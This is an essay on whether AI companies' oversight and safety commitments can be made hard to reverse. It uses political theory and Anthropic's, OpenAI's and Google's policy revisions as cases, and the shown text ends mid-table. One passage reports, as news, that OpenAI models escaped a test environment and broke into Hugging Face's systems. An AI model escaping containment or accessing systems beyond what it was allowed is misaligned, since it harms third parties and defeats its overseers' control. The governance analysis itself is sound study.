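# Whether AI developers' oversight commitments can be made durable against later change

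## What oversight commitments are and what makes a rule hard to change

An oversight commitment is a promise by a company that some person, body or rule will check or limit its decisions about AI safety. Companies that develop advanced AI have made such promises by publishing safety policies, setting up safety committees, giving an independent trust the power to choose directors, keeping a nonprofit in control of a business, and reaching agreements with governments. Many of these promises concern future decisions, such as whether to hold back a model when its safeguards are not ready. By the time the company faces such a decision, the leaders who made the promise may have left or changed their minds, and whoever runs the company then will decide whether to keep the promise.

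A commitment is durable when later managers, directors or investors cannot easily remove it or make it ineffective. Almost no rule inside a company is permanent, because enough of the right people acting together can change nearly anything, but some rules are harder to change than others. The difficulty includes the consents and votes a company must obtain, the time and money it must spend, and the publicity, legal exposure and lost trust it must accept.

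### Who decides inside a company, and under which documents

A board of directors oversees a corporation and chooses its chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. Stockholders own the company's shares, and ordinarily they elect the directors and may remove them. Directors also owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty rather than for themselves, and stockholders can sue directors who breach it. Explaining its own governance in 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that all the main ways of holding directors accountable encourage them to favor stockholders' financial interests, because only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and directors often receive stock as pay.

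How hard a commitment is to change also depends on which document contains it. A certificate of incorporation is the founding legal document that a corporation files with the state, and the company can change it only by the votes that the law and the certificate require. Bylaws are rules for internal business, such as how to call a meeting or fill a committee, and at many companies the board can amend them without asking stockholders. A board resolution is a recorded decision that the directors adopt by vote, and the next board can reverse it by another vote. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has its own voting rules for each. The same sentence about safety testing is therefore usually harder to delete from a certificate than from a resolution, and easiest to delete from a policy that the chief executive can rewrite alone.

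Some AI developers have also chosen an unusual legal form, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct affects, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC and has acknowledged the form's limits. Directors have legal room to weigh the public interest, but the public cannot elect them or hold them accountable. To fill that gap, a company can add a mission guardian, which is a person or body, not chosen by investors, with the power to put the company's mission ahead of investors' wishes. But somebody can also change the rules that give a guardian its powers, so the question of durability applies to those rules too.

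### Why a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

The standard picture of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his orders while the song lasts. The social theorist Jon Elster has written about this scene for decades. In *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter on how and why people bind themselves, he grants that people usually do better with more options, but the interesting cases are those in which a person gains by giving options up. The *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book (Elster 2000) separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the devices they use to do it. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) examines the traditional account, in which people bind themselves while calm to prevent decisions they would otherwise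 make in the grip of passion.

Even if no one acts rashly, an AI company can break a promise because the benefits come before the burdens. A company that promises to hold back unsafe models may win trust, recruits and goodwill as soon as it makes the promise. The burden comes later, perhaps when a model is finished, a rival has just released a similar one, and the promised safeguards need another four months.

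Economists call this the commitment problem. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, a study of why powerful politicians obey constitutions, illustrates it with an example from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government would rather that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, its best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build even if the government announces in advance that there will be no levees, and the government ends up paying for them. A law against building there would work. An AI developer's promise to pause could fail in the same way. Investors and staff who expect the company to break the promise will plan and spend accordingly, and their spending will make breaking it more attractive when the time comes to decide.

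In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) treated commitment as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. He gave the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves little. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then paying $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in all. The seller can see that this is more than the house is worth to him.

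Schelling then pointed out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. So the contract mostly moves the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. Anyone whose consent a company needs before it can drop an oversight commitment is in the same position as the third party. How well the commitment is protected depends largely on how insulated that person is from the company's inducements.

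How durable a promise is also depends on who receives it. Legal textbooks list being open to lawsuits as one of a corporation's privileges, which Schelling explained by noting that few people would lend to or contract with a company they could not sue. A lender can enforce the promise it receives, or waive it. When a company publishes a safety policy, the public usually has no right to sue if the company breaks it, and cannot release the company from it either.

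Thomas Hobbes thought a sovereign could not bind itself, since whoever can make a law can repeal it: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Levinson extends this worry to institutions. The usual remedy for a weak promise is to hand the decision to another body, such as a court or a central bank. This works only if the members of that body keep wanting what the promise was for and keep their power. Scholars often take the second condition for granted, but a later majority that dislikes a policy the court protects could abolish the court along with the policy. Whatever made the promise fragile should make the institution fragile too, unless something else protects the institution.

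Elster came to doubt the comparison with Ulysses on different grounds. The historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than the view that constitution-makers are chiefly binding themselves, and he notes that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Company founders are often trying to bind others too. They may trust themselves but worry about the investors and executives who will come after them. In a passage from Spinoza that Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Ulysses thanks his comrades afterwards for having disobeyed him. An investor who buys in years later and finds that a rule blocks a profitable launch has no reason to be grateful, because he never asked to be bound.

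### What raises the revision cost

The most direct protection is to require more people's agreement. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as any individual or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In Greece, a government needs the parliament's agreement to change a law. In the United States, a change needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of each chamber override the President. As the number of veto players rises, fewer changes can satisfy all of them. The distance between their views also matters, for companies as well as governments. A veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing veto players does not make change harder, because any change the others accept will suit this one too. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". For example, a French president from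 the same camp as the parliamentary majority has a formal veto, but it makes no difference until a president from another camp takes office.

Requiring several people's consent to weaken a safety rule protects the rule more when those people judge independently. Suppose a company needs three people's consent, and each agrees with probability 0.5. If the three judge independently, all of them agree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If the chief executive picked all three and they always decide alike, the chance of unanimous consent under the same formal rule is 50%, the same as with one consent-holder.

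A rule is less likely to survive repeated attempts to change it, because its opponents only have to win one vote. The last column below assumes five attempts, with each person deciding afresh each time.

| How the three consent-holders decide | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12.5% | 49% |
| Two independently, the third copies one of them | 25% | 76% |
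| All alike | 50% | 97% |

Someone who refused last year will probably refuse again, so the last column, which treats each decision as independent, overstates the danger where people's views are settled. The danger is greater than the column shows where the company can replace a refuser between attempts.

Strong vetoes can themselves be weakened or abolished. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied upper houses and similar bodies in parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies, some of which, including Denmark, have abolished theirs. They found that restrictive veto institutions were more likely to lose powers or be abolished unless their make-up consistently matched that of the governing majority. The vetoes that last may therefore be disproportionately those that seldom block decisions, so an oversight body's survival for ten years is weak evidence that it has constrained anything.

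Raising the share of votes needed to change a rule can make it harder to change, as adding consent-holders does. A supermajority requirement sets that share above one half, such as at 75% or 85%. As the share rises, fewer changes can pass, and sometimes none can. Tsebelis gives an example in which lowering the threshold made change easier. European governments had in practice required unanimity in their Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. They then passed hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years.

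Absent voters also make a rule harder to change when the threshold is a share of everyone entitled to vote rather than of those who do vote. Tsebelis calculates that a motion needing a majority of all members requires two thirds of those present if a quarter are absent, and everyone present if half are. The same applies to shareholder votes. If a change needs 75% of all shares and the owners of 15% never vote, its supporters must win about 88% of the votes cast. Concentrated ownership can make such a change harder or easier, since one investor with just over a quarter of the shares can block it alone, while a few allied investors with three quarters can easily pass it.

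A mandatory delay is easier to adopt and probably underrated. In another version of Schelling's house sale, the buyer is an agent whose directors have authorized $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The directors are free to raise the figure, but they cannot do it in time for the sale. If a developer is tempted to change a rule because a rival is about to launch or a funding round is about to close, a required wait of some months could outlast the temptation. It would also give opponents of the change time to organize, provided they hear about it.

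Schelling argues that staking one's reputation on a promise is binding only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether it was kept. He borrows the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jewelry store's plate glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. Much of what protects a voluntary safety policy is the uproar that breaking it would cause, and this protects clear promises better than vague ones. If a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", Schelling notes, no one can reliably tell whether it has complied. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards has the same defect. Outsiders can reliably tell whether a developer has kept a promise to publish the results of named tests before each release, although those results are only a proxy for the safety that people care about.

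Reputation has limits even where everything is visible. According to Levinson, it sustains cooperation when the long-term gains are large, the parties are patient, the terms are clear, and the game continues indefinitely. The last condition is doubtful for AI developers. A company whose leaders believed the next model would decide the whole contest would care much less about its reputation afterwards.

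An outside enforcer can hold a company to its commitments when reputation fails. Companies are easier to bind this way than governments, because a court can order a corporation to keep a contract or obey its own certificate of incorporation, while Hobbes's sovereign has no power above it to enforce its promises. But someone must have the legal right to bring the case, learn of the breach in time, and be willing to pay for the lawsuit.

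The protection that takes longest to develop comes from people arranging their lives around a rule. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes how people learn skills and build relationships that suit the existing arrangement. Each such investment makes the arrangement harder to leave, so a rule may be much harder to drop in its twentieth year than in its first. Levinson adds that a rule can create its own supporters. For example, homeowners defend the tax deduction for mortgage interest, and a town that restricts smoking gains support for the restriction as smokers quit or move away. A company's safety promises could similarly gain support by attracting employees who care about them, and lose it if those employees leave.

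It is uncertain how far this applies to companies. Pierson contrasts politics with business, where a firm's owners have clear authority, tend to share the goal of profit, and are usually well placed to reorganize the firm as they choose. We would therefore expect habit and dependence to cause less lock-in in a company than in a welfare state, although how long early company rules last is an empirical question. Interests are also not the only thing that keeps rules in place. Chafetz, a law professor replying to Levinson, argues that people stay loyal to a constitution partly because they feel morally obliged to accept the community's decisions. Directors and engineers may feel a similar obligation toward a founding promise, though it would be rash to rely on that alone.

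Levinson also offers a reason why a procedure may be easier to entrench than an outcome. Members of a university department who disagree bitterly about whom to hire could not agree on any single appointment. Yet they may all defer to an appointments committee, because the alternative is permanent fighting and each faction expects to win some of the time. By this logic, a company would more readily accept a standing body that decides many questions than a flat prohibition. But this holds only if each side wins sometimes. An oversight body that can only stop releases offers the commercial side of the company no wins, and so gives it little reason to keep the body.

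### Changing the text, hollowing it out, replacing the people

A company can also escape a rule without openly changing it. It can hollow the rule out, leaving it formally in place but removing its effect, for example through vacancies, lack of staff or narrow interpretation. Or it can leave the rule and its powers intact and replace the people in charge of them with someone more agreeable.

Thomas Jefferson's Republicans did all of this within a few years. The outgoing Federalist Party had tried to entrench itself in the federal courts in 1801. Levinson recounts that the Republicans repealed that year's Judiciary Act, which was a formal change, and began to impeach Federalist judges in order to replace them. They also intimidated the Supreme Court, which the Federalists still controlled, so that it kept its powers on paper but stopped using them against the new government.

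Levinson argues that formal entrenchment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule hard to change in practice. Politicians may ignore, reinterpret or override a rule that is nearly impossible to amend, and Americans have transformed the powers of their federal government largely without changing the constitutional text. An ordinary statute with enough political support can last for generations.

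Some ways around a company's rule are easier than others, and people who want to escape the rule can take the easiest. Suppose that a certificate of incorporation gives a safety committee the right to block a release, and that stockholders can delete this right only with 85% of the votes. If the chief executive fills the committee's seats, the executive can get around the right without a stockholder vote. The executive can leave seats empty until the committee lacks a quorum, cut its staff so that it never sees the test results in time, or appoint three friends, which is the case in the bottom row of the table. Judging the arrangement therefore requires knowing who appoints the members, how long they serve, who can dismiss them, and who pays for their advice, as well as the amendment threshold.

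Hollowing out a commitment is also harder to detect than deleting it. Deleting a clause involves a vote and leaves a dated document. But a seat left vacant deliberately can look like the result of a slow search, and a narrow reading of "dangerous" can look honest, as it sometimes is. Publicity is therefore least effective against hollowing out, unless the commitment includes observable duties, such as a deadline for filling seats.

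### The case for leaving room to change

The value of a durable rule depends on whether the rule is good, or at least better than what later leaders would choose under pressure. People who like the status quo will like stability, and people who dislike it will want change. Tsebelis calls this a tautology, though one that people often ignore. Levinson allows that settled rules also spare everyone the disruption of repeated reversals, but this benefit is modest when the rule is bad.

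Early rules about AI are likely to be flawed because the people writing them have to guess what future systems will be able to do, which tests will detect danger, and how rivals and governments will act. A company could bind itself to a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, and then spend its safety budget on passing it. The mechanisms that entrench rules don't filter out bad ones, since people adapt to bad rules as readily as to good ones. Pierson repeats the economic historian Douglass North's observation that where institutions reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates.

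A harsher objection concerns motive. Levinson warns that what looks like a community restraining itself may be one group extending its power over those who come later. Founders who make their own arrangements impossible to change may be protecting the mission, themselves or, quite possibly, both, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

The Ulysses story leaves out these difficulties because Ulysses knows where the Sirens are and that the danger ends once the ship has passed. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc 2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, opens with a puzzle for graduate students: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? The answer is easy in the poem, but a chief executive who asks to relax a safety rule may be giving in to the temptation the rule was meant to guard against, or may have learned something that the people who wrote the rule did not know. The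 request will sound much the same either way.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose some of its directors. The company wanted an arrangement that would be hard to undo, but admitted that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try". Under the 2023 design, most changes needed the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the stockholders, but a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the majority required for this override grows over time because experience accumulates and the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful.

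Rising thresholds are a reasonable answer to uncertainty, but they assume that a company discovers its design mistakes before the stakes become high. If the technology advances faster than the company learns, the rule becomes hard to change while it is still wrong, or the danger arrives while the rule is still easy to change. Another approach is to fix who must agree to a change and leave the detailed rules open to revision with that person's consent. This handles surprises better because that person can weigh new evidence. But it depends almost entirely on the person's independence, which, judging by the table above, is the easiest thing to lose without anyone noticing. A company could also make a rule easy to tighten and hard to loosen, although in a field this young, people will disagree about which changes count as tightening.

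The first question about any particular device is who can change it, whether by amending its text, withholding its resources or choosing its members. The next is what vote they need, and whether the voters are really independent of one another. It also matters how long a change takes to come into effect, and who learns of it in time to object. The last question is who has both the right and the motive to sue if the company ignores the rule.

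## Safety policies a company can rewrite by itself

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards those capabilities require. Most frameworks use thresholds. The company names a capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and lists the protections it will have ready before it trains or releases a model with that capability. Anthropic published the first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents.

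A company can adopt or change its safety framework without any outsider's agreement. Under the early versions of the RSP, Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving amendments, but it did not need the Trust's consent. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, but management makes the final decisions, as The Decoder reported. Some developers also write separate documents to comply with statutes, but they can still rewrite their frameworks freely.

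A company may need only one board vote to change its safety policy. Beyond that, the deterrents are publicity and lost trust. Anthropic's policy is the best test of how well these protect a commitment, because it contained the clearest promise to pause and the company later removed that promise.

### The pause commitment and its escape clause

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each matched to a level of capability. In it, Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to comply with the next level's safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage and much of the later argument about what it meant in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

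The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote the policy's example of a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. The second version, from October 2024, set a much weaker condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

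Few people expected the emergency described in the first version to happen. The second version's trigger comes close to describing ordinary competition in a field where several companies reach similar capabilities within months of one another. Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic could also get out of its commitments by revising the policy, which the policy had always allowed.

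Many people nevertheless took the pause commitment as firm, and some had heard this from Anthropic's staff. When a critic complained that the policy left unclear when the company would actually pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company's future decisions. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, said the early versions contained ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". He also faulted himself and his colleagues for presenting the commitments as more binding than they proved to be.

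Hubinger had thought the policy had a substantial chance of one day forcing a pause. Habryka opened a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz noted that its probability was about zero by April 2026.

### What version 3.0 dropped, kept and added

Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The table lists the main changes, following Williams and Freund. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

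| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Pause training and release | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A requirement for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Safeguards specified in advance | Two levels beyond current capabilities | The next level only |
| A model crosses the first threshold for automating AI research | Make an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | Threshold replaced by a higher one; pursue goals in a Roadmap |
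| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic weakened only its promises about future safeguards and kept the protections it already had. It still promises, whatever its rivals do, to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These include classifiers that screen what people ask the model and what it answers, limits on access, and security controls. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and an annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The commitment problem would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, since Anthropic had already built the protections it kept but not the ones it dropped.

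The Risk Reports are new and go further than the documents companies usually publish with a model. They cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they must give the company's reasons for going ahead. If the decision to go ahead depends partly on a comparison with the risk that rivals already create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An independent party reviews a report only if Anthropic judges that it has significantly redacted the report and the model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate the work of top research teams in fields that matter for international security.

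Anthropic also now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy that it describes as "ambitious but achievable". One goal is to start moonshot projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security. The company says the goals are not hard commitments, but that falling short would reflect poorly on it.

Version 3.0 no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks, and it drops an earlier reference to cyber operations as a capability under assessment. These deletions attracted less attention than others, and Anthropic did not explain either one in the policy.

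### The reasons, and the case against them

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was not employed at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, but he had helped develop the general idea of such policies. He argues first that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful and lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument to TIME, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

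Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic into very expensive security work or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track.

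The second argument is a stronger objection to letting a company judge its own thresholds than to thresholds themselves. If an outside body had decided when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic's wish to avoid the consequences would have mattered much less. Version 3.0 reduces the pressure by removing the consequences, but Anthropic still does the judging. As Williams and Freund point out, it sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact.

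The argument about rivals is stronger, but it could just as well have been made in 2023, and a promise to pause would have mattered precisely because there was competition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, told Anthropic's staff that people want commitments they can rely on when circumstances are unfavorable. He added that the company had used its commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people worried about safety. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment.

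Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it. But he also thought the company was wrong to have published the policy, and that people should hold it accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but argued that it should stop using the word "commitment" for statements of intent.

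Williams and Freund at first viewed the change rather negatively, then became more positive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused, kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise openly and added other measures. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, and admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will not. They also suggest undemanding promises that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

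Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot show that they are dangerous either. For example, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a serious risk, and nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused in such a period would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Chris Painter of the evaluation organization METR worried that, without a tripwire, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

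Anthropic needed no outsider's consent to revise its policy. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, and he cites the year it took as proof that Anthropic could not revise the policy at will. But Anthropic spent that year on internal persuasion and drafting. No rule required it to take that long, and a management in more of a hurry could have moved faster. According to Mowshowitz, the board approved the final text only shortly before publication. Anthropic then faced hostile headlines and lost the trust of some people who had defended it. Nine months later, it listed its shares on Nasdaq.

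Rewriting the policy may even have been easier for Anthropic than using the escape clause. To use the clause, the company would have had to release an AI system while announcing that such systems, including its own, posed a serious risk.

### A threshold met in November 2026

Under Version 3.0, a model meets the threshold for automated AI research if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic had earlier used this measure for the higher of its two research thresholds. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the filing for its share sale, it stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

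People at Anthropic generally understood the old policy's higher threshold to require protecting the model weights against state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that within two years without a pause or something equally slow. Under version 3.0, the threshold instead commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

Anthropic did slow down, however. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to alignment and security.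 It also began an experiment of waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research to make later models more capable.

Meeting the threshold does not appear to have caused the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's 26 October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, two weeks before the company declared the threshold met. The post's main complaint is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when the work is finished. Its author still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

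These events give some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty, because Anthropic declared a high threshold met once doing so placed little burden on it. They also suggest that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic chose the length of this delay itself and can choose differently next time.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI loosened its framework earlier and with less argument. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the April 2025 version, it might release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), attached conditions, but the company itself decides whether they are met. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly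 acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

The 2025 framework has two capability levels. "High" models need safeguards before release, and "Critical" models also need them during development. But the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI did not specify the safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI intended to specify them before any model reached that level.

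OpenAI did not do so in time. On 7 August 2026 it determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, found that the company had not updated the framework in 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework does not mention that OpenAI now consists of a nonprofit and a separate public benefit corporation. This makes it seem unlikely that OpenAI reviewed the text and chose to leave it unchanged, though its promise to review and "potentially" update the framework allowed for that. Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it needed them.

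Yet OpenAI did pause some of its work after its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to release. The company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI accepted new monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

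The framework also calls for OpenAI to stop further development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI paused many of Astra's workloads and let others continue if they met its new security requirements. Whether this complied with the framework depends on what counts as a sufficient safeguard, which the text did not define. OpenAI was therefore setting the standard while deciding whether it had met it. A company that leaves a rule incomplete can gain this kind of discretion without deleting the rule. In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

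### Google's principles and the wider retreat

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it issued new principles without the list, and two of its executives defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI. Google did not need anyone else's permission to drop the pledge, which had lasted almost seven years.

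That same month Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended the safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a company survey, which only five of the companies answered. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several panelists share its concerns.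 A different panel might well have given different grades, but the finding about pause pledges depends mostly on published texts that anyone can compare.

Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+. When all the leading companies retreat together, a ranking does little to punish any one of them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, all four companies had also promised governments not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep the promise by raising them.

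Promises about present conduct have a mixed record too. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, counting only what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also score zero under this method. The public cannot tell such a company from one that has done nothing, which makes the promise hard to enforce through reputation.

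### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies that would abandon a pause commitment for fear of stopping alone could instead promise to stop only if the others do. This works if every company prefers a general slowdown to a race and holds back only because it fears slowing alone. It fails if one capable company prefers to race whatever the others do. Karnofsky thinks some developers not far behind the leaders have that preference and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Tech Trenches said that Anthropic would never have to keep an earlier pledge, which applied only if every rival also slowed.

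The wording of the condition greatly affects the chance that a pledge takes effect. Suppose a company has five rivals and each will comply with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. A pledge that requires all five to comply has a 33% chance of taking effect. If it requires only four, the chance rises to 74%, but the company may then have to slow down while one rival does not, and that rival might be the strongest.

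Williams and Freund point out that the old RSP started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Companies know little about one another's internal models and protections, so Anthropic will often be unsure whether these conditions are met. In that case, the old policy kept the strong safeguards in place, while version 3.0 leaves them out. Version 3.0 also has one condition that is easier to meet. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable.

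On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed a version of these policies that developers would share. Altman had already backed Amodei's call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Their proposal doesn't set a number for the first limit or provide for a body to judge whether companies comply.

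Unlike the earlier frameworks, it does suggest a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and has begun publishing its own figures.

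Kaplan replied on 4 December, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. This is a serious objection to any pledge based on a single metric. Adding other evaluations would help, but with each one companies would have more to disagree about when deciding whether a rival had exceeded the limit.

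Publishing comparable figures is still useful because a company can't act on a condition it can't observe. But OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate their own figures, and under a voluntary pledge each would decide for itself whether the other's conduct had released it from the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legislation that would take this decision away from the companies. According to La Nación, his proposals include outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and regulators who could block the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

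## Safety teams, board committees and outside reviewers

A company that writes its own safety policy can still let someone else check whether it complies. The checkers may be employees, directors or outsiders, and a different person can end each kind of oversight.

| Body | Who creates and ends it | What it relies on | Ways to weaken it without a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | A manager, by assigning people | Computing power, staff | Refuse its requests, move its people |
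| Board committee | The board, by resolution | Papers from management, directors' time | Send papers late, leave a seat empty |
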